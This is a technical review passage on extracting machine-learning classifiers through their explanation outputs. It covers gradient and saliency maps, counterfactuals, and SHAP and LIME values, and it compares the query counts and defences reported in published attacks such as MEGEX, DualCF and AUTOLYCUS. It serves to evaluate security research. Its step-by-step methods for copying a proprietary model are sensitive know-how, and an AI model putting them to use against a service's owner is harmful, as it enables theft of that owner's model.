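On MNIST, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, copying the same architecture took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones. Softmax regression took a single gradient query, a saving of about a thousandfold. But for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger standard networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy only tenfold. This is probably because a deep network's slope changes very often as the input changes, so each gradient describes the network only in a tiny neighbourhood of the queried input.

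Since a single query was enough to extract the softmax regression model, the target almost certainly returned the gradients of all ten class scores. One gradient has 784 entries, too few to determine the weights of ten digit classes. A service that shows one heat map for the predicted class would return a tenth as many values per query.

The reduction in queries also depended on the attacker's knowledge of the target's architecture. With gradients, a two-layer surrogate of a one-layer MNIST target still needed 100 times fewer queries, but a one-layer surrogate of a two-layer target needed only ten times fewer, and only at first. Gradients reduced queries tenfold for a VGG11 surrogate of a ResNet-18 target, but barely helped when the two were swapped.

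Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images and queried random noise. On the MNIST convolutional network, 10 gradient queries gave 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries gave 71%. On the CIFAR-10 network, 10 gradient queries gave 50%, while 10,000 ordinary queries gave 11%, barely better than guessing. A classifier may give nearly the same scores to every noise image, but its gradients still depend on its weights.

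The interpretation of these ratios depends on whether the ordinary queries returned labels or scores. Oksuz and colleagues describe them as label queries. In Milli and colleagues' theoretical analysis, however, each query returns the value f(x), and a footnote states that 784 queries identify a logistic model with 784 weights. With 784 labels, an attacker would learn at most one bit per weight. The experiments use the cross-entropy between two models' outputs, which also suggests scores, although the paper once refers to querying the target "for labels". The hundredfold saving is therefore probably over scores. The saving over labels should be larger, but Milli and colleagues did not measure it.

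They also measured accuracy instead of label agreement. This makes little difference on MNIST, where a surrogate with 95% accuracy would agree with a 99% accurate target on 94% to 96% of pictures. It can matter more on CIFAR-10, where a surrogate with 75% accuracy could agree with a 90% accurate target on 65% to 85% of pictures.

Smoothing the gradients made practically no difference to the attack. SmoothGrad makes saliency maps less noisy by adding random noise to several copies of the picture and averaging their gradients. Milli and colleagues used ten copies and chose the amount of noise that gave the clearest maps. They expect that enough noise would weaken the attack.

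### Gradients for data-free extraction

Data-free extraction uses many of its queries to estimate gradients. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that measuring the gradient for one image pixel by pixel takes more than 100,000 queries. This is consistent with the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values.

Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, replaced the estimates with gradients that the service returns. As in DFME, a generator looks for pictures on which the target's scores pₖ and the surrogate's scores qₖ differ. By the chain rule, the gradient of their disagreement D is

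∇D(x) = Σ ( ∂D/∂pₖ · ∇pₖ(x) + ∂D/∂qₖ · ∇qₖ(x) ), summed over all classes k

The attacker can compute ∇qₖ from its own surrogate and the two derivatives of D from the scores. The explanation provides the only missing term, ∇pₖ, which is the gradient of the target's score. If the target gives "cat" 60% and the surrogate gives it 50%, the generator changes the pixels that raise the target's score fastest relative to the surrogate's. The generator trains exactly as it would if the attacker had the target's parameters.

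The 2021 study reports the following accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MEGEX | 1 million | 72.1% |
| MEGEX | 10 million | 90.4% |
| MEGEX | 20 million | 92.3% |
| DFME, estimated gradients | 20 million | 80.6% |

Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a later version of the study, DFME reached 81.13% accuracy with 20 million queries and MEGEX reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million, one-eighth as many.

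The eightfold figure depends on a weak baseline. The original DFME paper reports 88.1% for the attack with 20 million queries. MEGEX passed that level between 1 and 10 million queries, so the saving against this stronger baseline is between twofold and twentyfold.

One reason the saving is not larger is that DFME already works with rough gradient estimates. Another is that MEGEX uses the explanations only to train the generator. It trains the surrogate on scores alone, whereas Milli and colleagues used gradients as a training target. An attack that used the gradients to train both the generator and the surrogate might save more queries.

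### Processed gradients

Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up with the same short title, *MEGEX*, state that services usually process gradients before showing them. They tested SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from an all-zero image to the input, then multiplies each entry by the input's matching pixel value.

| Target and queries | Raw gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
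|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 million | as good as full access to the target | about 60% accuracy with 25 copies, 40% with 1 or 10 | about 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 million | about equal to DFME | about equal to DFME | worse |
| SVHN, 1 million | about equal to an untrained generator | the same | the same |

On CIFAR-10, only raw gradients worked well. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that smoothed gradients hindered the attack on that data set. On Fashion-MNIST, raw and smoothed gradients ended no better than DFME's estimated gradients, and label agreement hardly differed between the attacks. On SVHN, a generator that never learned did equally well, so those results are not evidence about explanations. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder data sets require more accurate gradients.

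Smoothing hurt this attack but not the one by Milli and colleagues, probably because the two attacks use gradients differently. Milli and colleagues train the surrogate on real pictures and their scores, so an inaccurate gradient only adds noise to one part of the loss. In this attack, only gradients guide the generator, so inaccurate ones lead it to produce useless pictures.

The evidence that Integrated Gradients protect a target is weak. To undo the averaging, the attacker asks for explanations of x and of (1 + α)x, a slightly brighter copy, and divides the difference by α. This gives each entry of the gradient multiplied by its pixel value, but the formula in Miura and colleagues' paper omits the division by pixel values needed to recover the gradient. The paper also sets α to 10⁻⁸, so small that 1 + α rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and does not state which precision the experiments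 used. The method recovered gradients from four-layer networks but not from ResNet-18, where even a small change in brightness crosses many changes in slope. Miura and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's depth, but a better implementation might extract more from the same explanations.

### What deployed services return

Milli and colleagues referred in 2018 to a "hypothetical explanation API", and there is still little evidence that commercial services return raw gradients for every class. Miura and colleagues give Google Cloud as an example of a provider, which offered Integrated Gradients in 2022. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how to design and evaluate extraction attacks, counts gradient-based explanations as a third kind of output beside labels and scores. Its example is Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at one network layer, usually the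 last convolutional one, to mark the most influential regions of an image. For a standard ResNet and a 224 by 224 pixel image, that layer has 7 by 7 positions, so the map contains 49 independent numbers, compared with 150,528 in a full gradient.

Preparing a gradient for display can remove further information. Heat maps often show absolute values, scaled so that the brightest pixel is 1. In the two-feature example, the gradient (0.470, −0.235) would become (1, 0.5), losing its signs and magnitude. The attacker would then need two more scores to find the weights, for a total of three queries, the same as without an explanation. The large savings in this section apply to services that return the gradient values themselves.

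### Saliency maps as a training target

An attacker can still train the surrogate to imitate a processed map. The attacker computes the same kind of map on the surrogate and adds the difference between the two maps to the loss, as Milli and colleagues did with raw gradients. The attacker only needs to know which explanation method the service uses and does not have to recover the gradient from the map.

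Oksuz and colleagues describe several image attacks of this kind by Yan and colleagues. One of them, DTMEA, trains the same design with and without explanations, which allows a direct comparison. Explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are easy data sets and probably left little room for improvement. These gains are for a fixed number of queries, so they do not measure how many queries explanations save.

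*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2023) added an explanation loss to data-free extraction and tested it on SVHN and CIFAR-10. With Grad-CAM or LIME maps, the attack outperformed DFME. When the service slightly altered its maps as a defence, the attack's accuracy changed by only 0.49 points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The size of the change alone doesn't show whether the altered maps kept the useful information or the attack had gained little from the original maps.

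A third attack in the series, XaMEA, also works against services that return no explanations. The attacker derives saliency maps from the target's predictions and keeps part of the advantage. These maps contain no information about the target beyond its predictions, so this part of the gain must come from making better use of those predictions. Some of the benefit that studies attribute to returned saliency maps may also come from this better use of predictions.

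More recent work applies the method to graphs, such as molecules, where an explanation marks the atoms and bonds that determined the prediction. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) trains the surrogate to mark the same parts as the target. It also alters the unmarked parts and assumes that the target's prediction would stay the same, which turns one answer into several training examples without further queries. On the NCI109 molecule dataset, Oksuz and colleagues report that this approach raised agreement with the target by 11.59 percentage points over extraction from predictions alone. The gain varied with the architecture and the explanation method.

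## Extraction from counterfactual explanations

An attacker who sees only labels needs a line search of about ten queries to locate one point on the decision boundary. If the service returns the nearest counterfactual, the attacker gets such a point from a single query.

### What an exact counterfactual reveals

In the two-feature example, the target predicts class 1 at (0, 0), and the nearest input with the other label is (−0.2, 0.1). The log-odds there are 2 × (−0.2) − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0, so this point lies on the boundary. The line from (0, 0) to the counterfactual must meet the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise another boundary point would be nearer. The weight vector is also perpendicular to the boundary, so it must be a multiple of (2, −1). With weights (2, −1), the constant must be 0.5 to make the log-odds zero at (−0.2, 0.1), and the label at (0, 0) shows which side is class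 1. One answer is therefore enough to predict every label of the target, whereas the line searches needed 23 labels. As with labels, the common scale of the parameters stays unknown.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues) proves that one counterfactual is enough to extract a linear classifier with any number of features, provided that the distance measure is differentiable. This includes straight-line distance but excludes city-block distance, which adds up the changes to all features, and the measure that counts only the largest change.

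With city-block distance, the nearest counterfactual to (0, 0) is (−0.25, 0), because changing x₁ moves the log-odds twice as fast as changing x₂. This gives the attacker one boundary point and shows that x₁ has the larger weight, but doesn't reveal the ratio of the weights. A second query at (0, 0.4) returns (−0.05, 0.4), and the two points fix the line. For p features, Otto and colleagues need p + 1 counterfactuals, unless a starting point lies on the boundary. The first shows the direction in which the service moves inputs. The attacker then picks p starting points that lead to different boundary points, since two inputs that differ only in x₁ would give the same boundary point.

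Extracting a linear model with 100 features takes one counterfactual if the counterfactuals minimize straight-line distance, and 101 if they minimize city-block distance. For the same model, equation solving needs 101 confidence scores and line searches need about 1,000 labels. A city-block counterfactual usually changes a single feature, so it carries about as much information as one confidence score.

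Some services may prefer robust counterfactuals, which keep the new label after any change up to a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.1, the robust counterfactual of (0, 0) is about (−0.29, 0.14), and an attacker who knows the margin can step back by 0.1 to reach the boundary. The attacker also needs the label of each starting point to know which way to step. Otto and colleagues count this as doubling the queries, to two for straight-line distance and 2p + 2 for city-block distance. The extra protection is slight, because one query is enough to get both from a service that returns the label with the counterfactual.

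All these results assume that the attacker knows the distance measure, can enter any real number for every feature and receives the exact optimum. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover approximate searches, categorical features or features that cannot change, such as a person's age.

### When the counterfactual is not the nearest point

Suppose the service's search stops at (−0.3, 0.1), slightly beyond the boundary. An attacker who treats this point as exact obtains log-odds of 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 and a surrogate with 94.8% uniform agreement. Agreement would fall further, to 87.5%, if the attacker mistook the sparse counterfactual (−0.25, 0) for a straight-line one and concluded that x₂ has no effect.

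Some tools return a real record, such as the most similar applicant whom the bank approved. That record can lie anywhere beyond the boundary, so the attacker learns little from its position about where the boundary runs. But the input and the record have different labels, so the attacker can start a line search between them.

### Counterfactuals as training examples

An attacker can also ignore the geometry and use counterfactuals as additional labelled examples. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced this attack. For each input, the attacker requests the label and one counterfactual, then trains a surrogate on both. With two classes, the counterfactual's label is always the opposite of the input's. The targets were small neural networks, and the counterfactuals came from DiCE, a tool that searches approximately. On the Adult census data, agreement depended on what the attacker knew about the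 training data:

| Attacker's knowledge | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Holds records of the same kind | 89.0–89.4% | 94.2–94.9% |
| Knows how each feature is distributed by itself | 86.2–86.5% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Neither, draws inputs uniformly | 81.6–82.3% | 83.7–85.8% |

Each range covers attackers with and without knowledge of the target's architecture, which made little difference.

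For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a surrogate on 8,059 labels without counterfactuals, and it reached only 81.3% agreement. This suggests that counterfactuals save over 98% of the queries, but the baseline is suspiciously weak. Its accuracy was 76.06%, and a model that always predicted an income of at most $50,000 would do about as well, because 75.9% of people in Adult are in that class, according to the counts in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024). Similarly, the baseline's accuracy on a set of credit card customers was 77.86%, and 77.88% of those customers did not default. Both surrogates had apparently learned to predict the larger class for almost everyone. Counterfactuals prevent this because every pair contains one example of each class, but an attacker with labels alone could also rebalance the training set.

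The comparison on COMPAS, which records whether criminal offenders reoffended, is more reliable because the dataset's classes are nearly equal in size. The better of two label-only surrogates reached 85.0% agreement from 1,192 labels, while surrogates trained on 100 queries with counterfactuals reached 87% to 89%. Counterfactuals gave higher agreement with about one-twelfth as many queries.

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, report a larger reduction in queries for an attacker without real data. Their attacker sent random inputs and also used the target's scores. On Give Me Some Credit, a data set about borrowers in financial distress, the attacker reached 80% agreement with 50 queries when using counterfactuals, but needed more than 1,000 without them. Much of this reduction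 may come from the counterfactuals' resemblance to real borrowers, since a generator trained to produce realistic records created them. An attacker who already held such records would gain less.

Aïvodji and colleagues also tested services that return three, five or seven counterfactuals per query. On Adult, agreement rose with the number of counterfactuals, since each one gives the attacker another labelled example without another query. Agreement also tended to rise when they set DiCE to favour closer and more varied counterfactuals. When Khouna and colleagues trained surrogates of decision trees, DiCE's approximate counterfactuals often gave better results than the exact nearest ones, so variety may matter more than exactness for this kind of attack.

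### The shifted boundary and DualCF

Training a surrogate on inputs and their counterfactuals biases its decision boundary. The counterfactuals lie close to the target's boundary while the original inputs can lie far from it, and training tends to place the surrogate's boundary midway between the two groups.

In the two-feature example, (0, 0) and (1, −0.5) have the same nearest counterfactual, (−0.2, 0.1). A surrogate with its boundary halfway between (0, 0) and the counterfactual has 93.8% uniform agreement. If the attacker queried (1, −0.5) instead, the halfway point would be (0.4, −0.2) and agreement would fall to 62.5%, no better than always predicting class 1. With many queries on both sides, the errors partly cancel, but if all the counterfactuals lie on one side, every pair shifts the boundary in the same direction.

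*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) removes the bias by sending each counterfactual back to the service and requesting its counterfactual. The attacker trains the surrogate on these two points, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary at similar distances, and leaves out the original input. Suppose the service searches until the new class has a score of 60%. For the input (0, 0) it returns (−0.362, 0.181), and for that point it returns (−0.038, 0.019). Their midpoint, (−0.2, 0.1), is on the boundary, and the line between them gives the boundary's direction. Two counterfactuals can therefore recover a linear classifier even if the attacker doesn't know the service's score threshold.

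Wang and colleagues also tested DualCF on neural networks, using two synthetic and three real data sets. DualCF had the highest agreement at small query budgets, ahead of both label-only training and the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, but the differences shrank as the number of queries grew. Raising the score threshold from 60% to 90% had little effect because the scores of trained networks rise steeply near the boundary. Straight-line distance worked better than city-block distance on the real data when queries were few, consistent with the results for linear classifiers.

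These comparisons may overstate DualCF's query efficiency, because Wang and colleagues plot agreement against the number of queries without stating whether both counterfactual requests count as queries. If the service returns the label together with the counterfactual, the simpler attack makes one request per starting input and DualCF makes two. A fair comparison would then give DualCF 100 starting inputs and the simpler attack 200. If labels and counterfactuals require separate requests, the simpler attack makes two requests per starting input and DualCF makes three, one for the label and two for the counterfactuals.

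### Counterfactuals for rejected applicants only

DualCF works only if the service explains favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. A bank has little reason to tell an approved applicant how to get rejected, and Dissanayake and Dutta consider services that explain only rejections more common, though they cite no survey of providers. For a linear target, this restriction adds few queries, because one exact counterfactual is enough to extract the model. If the service in the two-feature example explained only class 0, which covers 37.5% of the square, seven random inputs would include at least one from that class with 96% probability.

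For neural networks, Dissanayake and Dutta correct the bias by changing the loss. Ordinary training raises the surrogate's score at a counterfactual towards 100%, which pushes the boundary away from it. Their method, Counterfactual Clamping, only requires the score s for the favourable class to reach about 50%:

loss = −½ · ln s − ½ · ln(1 − s) − ln 2, if s is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

At s = 0.3 the loss is 0.09, and it falls to zero at 0.5. Inputs that are not counterfactuals keep the usual cross-entropy loss. With 400 queries and a surrogate of the target's architecture, the average agreement over 100 runs was:

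| Data set | Test agreement, ordinary loss | Test agreement, clamping | Uniform agreement, ordinary loss | Uniform agreement, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Dissanayake and Dutta also varied the kind of counterfactual on HELOC. With 200 queries, the results were:

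| Counterfactual | Test agreement, ordinary loss | Test agreement, clamping | Uniform agreement, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, straight-line distance | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| Nearest, city-block distance | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| DiCE, with some features fixed | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Nearest real record | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Robust | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Realistic, from an autoencoder | 78% | 82% | 78% |

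Sparse counterfactuals and real records prevent the one-query attack on linear classifiers, but they were almost as useful as exact counterfactuals for training a copy of the target. Only counterfactuals from the autoencoder, a network that generates realistic inputs, noticeably protected the target. When the attack used clamping on these counterfactuals, doubling the budget from 100 to 200 queries lowered the copy's agreement with the target on uniformly sampled inputs from 89% to 78%.

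### Curved boundaries

The right-angle argument also holds for smooth curved boundaries, except that the counterfactual then gives the direction only at the point where it lies. Each exact counterfactual therefore supplies a flat surface that touches the boundary. If the favourable region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it lies entirely on one side of each such surface. Together, the surfaces enclose it in a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Dissanayake and Dutta use a theorem about random polytopes to show that, with n counterfactuals and d features, the uniform disagreement falls in proportion to

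n^(−2/(d−1))

as n becomes large. Halving the disagreement takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features, 32 times as many with eleven and about 1,000 times as many with 21.

An attacker with only labels can achieve the same exponent, because connecting n random boundary points also gives a polytope whose error shrinks at this rate. Finding each point from labels takes a line search, so for such regions exact counterfactuals save roughly the queries used in that search. Extraction is still difficult when there are many features. The formula overestimates disagreement for trained networks. On Adult and HELOC, disagreement fell faster than predicted, probably because the networks' boundaries are flat over large areas.

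For ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the feature space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each. One exact counterfactual per cell then reveals the whole boundary. If the boundary crosses k cells, and a random input has a chance of at least v of leading to any given one of them, n random queries succeed with probability at least

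1 − k · (1 − v)^n

With k = 100 cells and v = 0.001, about 7,600 queries give a 95% chance of success. A more convoluted boundary crosses more cells and leaves each with a smaller share of the inputs, and both effects increase the number of queries needed. The values of k and v for real networks are unknown, which limits the formula's use for predicting query counts.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

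A decision tree changes its prediction only at thresholds of individual features, so a nearest counterfactual reveals a threshold directly. Khouna and colleagues use this in their Tree Reconstruction Attack:

1. Take a box in the feature space, at first the whole space, and query its centre.
2. Request the nearest counterfactual within the box.
3. If there is one, split the box at the value of each feature that changed and repeat the procedure on the parts.
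4. If there is none, the whole box has one label and is finished.

Suppose a tree predicts class 1 if x₂ is above 0.4 and x₁ is at most 0.7, with both features between 0 and 1. The counterfactual of the centre, (0.5, 0.5), is (0.5, 0.4), which reveals the threshold 0.4. Splitting the input space at this threshold gives an upper part with centre (0.5, 0.7), whose counterfactual, (0.7, 0.7), reveals the threshold 0.7. Three more queries confirm that each remaining box has a single label, for a total of five. The copy agrees with the target on every input.

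An informed attacker, who already knows the tree and only has to prove the copy right, needs at least 2n + 1 queries for n thresholds, so five is the minimum here. Khouna and colleagues call the largest factor by which a real attack can exceed this count its competitive ratio, a measure borrowed from research on robots exploring unknown buildings. In the worst case, the thresholds cut the space into a full grid. With sᵢ thresholds on feature i, the attack then needs

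2 · (s₁ + 1) · (s₂ + 1) · … · (s_m + 1) − 1

queries. Five features with four thresholds each give 6,249 queries, while the informed attacker may need only 41, a ratio of about 152. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other attack that splits the space in this way has a better worst case.

Their measured query counts were much lower. They copied random forests (which combine the votes of many trees) trained on COMPAS. Forests of 5 to 100 trees took 74 to 148 queries on average, although the largest had 9,151 nodes. Queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so ten times as many nodes took 2.4 times as many queries. COMPAS has only five features, three of them binary, so the trees repeat many of the same splits. Surrogates trained on counterfactuals reached 98% to 100% test agreement on these forests, but Khouna and colleagues gave them a fixed budget of 3,000 queries,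 so this does not show how many they needed.

On single trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding, which identifies leaves from confidence scores. Part of the saving comes from the fact that path-finding needs about 17 queries to locate each threshold at the precision used in the experiment, while a counterfactual gives the value directly. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the two data sets with the most features, Adult (41 features) and a set of student records (43).

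The attack requires more from the service than any other in this section, because the service must return the exact nearest counterfactual within any box the attacker specifies, or guarantee that the box contains none. Khouna and colleagues computed these answers with OCEAN, an optimisation program with full access to the target. A service that lets customers fix some features and limit others to a range comes close, but if it searches only approximately, failing to find a counterfactual does not prove that the box has a single label. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite explanation tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as a sign that platforms now explain predictions, but do not show that any of them returns exact counterfactuals to customers. The smallest query counts therefore apply to ideal explanations, and the results for DiCE and similar tools are a better guide to existing software.

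### Noisy counterfactuals as a defence

Ezzeddine and colleagues tested whether a service can protect its model by making counterfactuals less faithful to the training data. They used differential privacy to train the neural network that generates the counterfactuals. This technique limits how much any single training record can influence the result by capping the influence of individual examples and adding random noise at each training step.

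On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, an attacker with 50 to 200 queries reached 83% to 87% agreement with the target model using ordinary counterfactuals, and 60% to 75% using private ones, which are generated with added noise. Over all budgets up to 1,000 queries, private counterfactuals gave 60% to 83% agreement, little better than the 57% to 79% the attacker reached without counterfactuals. On California house prices, private counterfactuals were worse than using no counterfactuals, with at most 68% agreement compared with 75%. The noise removed most of the benefit to the attacker, but it also made the explanations less useful to customers.

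The experiment used one noise level and an attacker who did not adapt to the defence. Repeating a query would not average out the noise, because the service adds it when training its generator. But as long as a noisy counterfactual has a different label from the input, an attacker can find the boundary by a line search between the two, using about ten more labels. The defence may therefore raise the number of queries without preventing extraction.

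*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) embeds a hidden statistical mark in the counterfactuals. The mark can help the model's owner recognise a surrogate trained on them, but it does not increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

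## Extraction guided by feature-importance explanations

SHAP and LIME return one number per feature, as a gradient does. An attacker who knows the formula behind these numbers can use each one to write an equation in the target's parameters. Otherwise, the attacker can still use the numbers to rank the features, and use the ranking to choose which input to send next.

### SHAP values as equations

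For a linear function with weights w, the SHAP value of feature j at an input x is

φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − μⱼ)

where μⱼ is the feature's average in the background data, a sample of records with which the service compares each input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give this formula for features treated as independent. It applies to the log-odds of a logistic model, which are linear.

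The attacker usually doesn't know the averages, but they cancel out in the difference between two answers. Suppose they are 0.2 and −0.1 in the two-feature example:

| Query | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | Base value | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.6 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The SHAP values in the second row minus those in the first are (2, −1), the target's weights. The base value is the average log-odds over the background data. Added to the SHAP values, it gives the log-odds of the input, which at (0, 0) equal the constant, 0.5. (Lundberg and Lee's formula sets the base value itself equal to the constant, which is right only if all the averages are zero.)

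Two queries are enough to extract a model with any number of features, as long as every feature differs between the two inputs. The 112-feature logistic model of mushrooms would take two queries, compared with 113 using confidence scores. An attacker who already knows the feature averages needs only one query, as with a gradient explanation.

The subtraction fails if the service explains the probability instead of the log-odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability. If the service in the example explained the probability and used (0.2, −0.1) as its only background record, the two differences would be 0.358 and −0.163. Their ratio would be −0.46 instead of −0.5, so the direction of the boundary would be slightly wrong. The SHAP software has an option that gives the values in log-odds, but it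 averages the probabilities before converting them, so the simple formula is only approximate when there is more than one background record.

Correlated features cause a larger error. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes interventional SHAP values, which ignore correlations and follow the formula, from observational ones, which share credit among correlated features. If the service treated the two features as normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, observational values would give a difference of (1.25, −0.25) instead of the interventional (2, −1). Observational values still add up to the log-odds minus the base value, so each answer gives at least as much information as one score, and d + 1 answers are enough to recover a model with d features.

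LIME's weights are harder to turn into model parameters. By default, LIME divides each numeric feature into four bins and fits a linear model to randomly generated samples. For each feature, the linear model's only input is whether the sampled value falls in the same bin as the original one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that for a linear function, each LIME weight equals the function's own weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's average inside that bin and its average outside.

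With data spread evenly over the square, the bin edges in the two-feature example are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If LIME explained the log-odds at (0.25, 0.25), it would return about (0.67, −0.33), which has the right ratio. But for classifiers LIME explains a probability, so the ratio is again only approximate. All inputs in the same combination of bins also get the same explanation, apart from random variation in LIME's sampling. Two features have only 16 combinations, so an attacker soon runs out of new explanations.

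### AUTOLYCUS

The best-known attack on these explanations uses them only as a guide. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, assume a service that returns a label with a LIME or SHAP explanation. The attacker knows the target's model family and the range of each feature, and holds at least one example of each class. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Put the examples in a queue. Query the first one and receive its label and explanation.
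2. Select the most important features according to the explanation, usually three.
3. For each of these features, make copies of the input that differ only in that feature. With LIME, move the value just past an edge of its bin. With SHAP, which has no bins, add or subtract a fixed step.
4. Discard duplicates and impossible inputs, and put the other copies at the end of the queue.
5. Repeat until the query budget runs out, limiting the number of inputs per class so that no class dominates. Train a surrogate of the target's family on all the labelled inputs.

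One data set, Crop, matches soil and weather measurements to the crop that suits them. For an input that the target labels as orange, LIME ranks humidity first, followed by potassium and phosphorus. The attacker changes the humidity from 91.71 to 88.49, just past the edge of its bin, and leaves the other features unchanged. With SHAP and a step of 10, the attacker would raise potassium from 9 to 19 and discard the copy that lowers it to −1, because potassium can't be negative.

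Oksuz and colleagues attacked decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers on six data sets, with budgets of up to 1,000 queries. They compared their best results with query counts from earlier papers:

| Data set and target | AUTOLYCUS: queries and agreement | Explanation | Earlier attack: queries for 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, logistic regression | 100; 100% | LIME | Equation solving, 644 |
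| Iris, decision tree | 10; 100% | LIME | Path-finding, 246 |
| Breast Cancer, logistic regression | 100; 99.2% | SHAP | Equation solving, no published count |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1,000; 99.8% | SHAP | Equation solving, 1,485 |
| Adult, decision tree | 1,000; 93.7% | SHAP | Path-finding, 18,323 |

The query counts for equation solving make AUTOLYCUS look better than it is. The figure of 1,485 comes from Amazon's service, where hidden intervals raised the count from 109. The figure for Iris probably has the same origin, since a logistic model with four features and three classes has only 15 parameters. For Breast Cancer, Oksuz and colleagues guess that equation solving would take between 644 and 1,485 queries, but a two-class logistic model with 30 features takes 31 queries. In their later survey, they accept that they cannot give a ratio for this data set.

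AUTOLYCUS doesn't use confidence scores, so a label-only attack would be a better comparison. The study includes one for decision trees, an active-learning method called IWAL, which took 244,188 queries on Adult. But IWAL copied the tree completely, while AUTOLYCUS reached only 93.7% agreement. The perfect agreement on Iris is also weak evidence, because with only about 22 flowers in the test set, the true disagreement rate could still be above 12%.

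LIME was usually the more useful explanation. On Nursery, a data set of applications to nursery schools, surrogates built using LIME agreed with the target model about 91% of the time, compared with 81% for SHAP, even though the SHAP attacker started with five examples per class and the LIME attacker with one. Agreement also depended on how many features the attacker changed at each step. On an Adult logistic model with a budget of 1,000 queries, changing only the top feature gave at most 77% agreement, while changing the top five gave 95%.

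The attack also worked on some small neural networks, but it failed on images. A single pixel hardly affects the prediction, so all pixels get about the same importance and ranking them doesn't help the attacker. An attacker would need explanations of whole regions of the image, and would have to change whole regions at once.

When Oksuz and colleagues tested adding random noise to LIME's bin edges as a defence, agreement rose slightly because the noisy edges led to more varied queries. This suggests that the attack hardly depends on what the exact edges reveal about the target.

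### Ranking and bin edges tested separately

None of these experiments compares AUTOLYCUS with the same attack without the explanation. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *CUTPURSE*, separating the feature ranking from the bin edges and changing one at a time.

They used the same five model families but replaced Iris with Pendigits, which records handwritten digits as pen positions, giving 30 combinations of data set and model family. The budget was 100 queries for Breast Cancer and 1,000 for the other data sets. For each combination, they retrained the target on each of ten splits of the data. They also averaged the results over all the surrogates they trained, whereas the original study reported the surrogate that agreed best with the target on the test data, which inflates the result.

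To test the ranking, Magara and colleagues let the attack change three random features instead of the three most important. To test the edges, they let it start its steps from the input's current value instead of from the edge of the bin. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement each kind of information added, from the lowest to the highest of the five model families:

| Data set | Continuous features | SHAP ranking | LIME ranking | LIME bin edges |
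|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 7 of 7 | −5.5 to +1.3 | −4.0 to +6.8 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Pendigits | 16 of 16 | −1.9 to +2.7 | −6.9 to +0.1 | +0.4 to +18.6 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 of 30 | −0.3 to +2.3 | −5.6 to +6.0 | −10.2 to +11.2 |
| Adult | 3 of 11 | 0.0 to +2.5 | −6.0 to −0.3 | −1.8 to +2.6 |
| Nursery | 0 of 8 | −10.2 to +0.7 | −6.0 to +5.7 | −0.8 to +5.0 |
| Mushroom | 0 of 21 | −11.2 to +9.8 | −15.4 to +7.7 | −8.7 to +13.9 |
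| Mean of all 30 | | −0.16 | −0.64 | +6.66 |

On average, random features did as well as the most important ones. The 95% interval for the SHAP ranking runs from −1.77 to +1.35 points, so any general benefit is probably small. The attacker learns from a ranking which feature matters near the input, but not how far to move it before the label changes. Always changing the top three may also leave other features unexplored, which would fit AUTOLYCUS's poor results when it changed only one. SHAP rankings did help on Mushroom, by 9.8 points for trees and 6.9 for forests.

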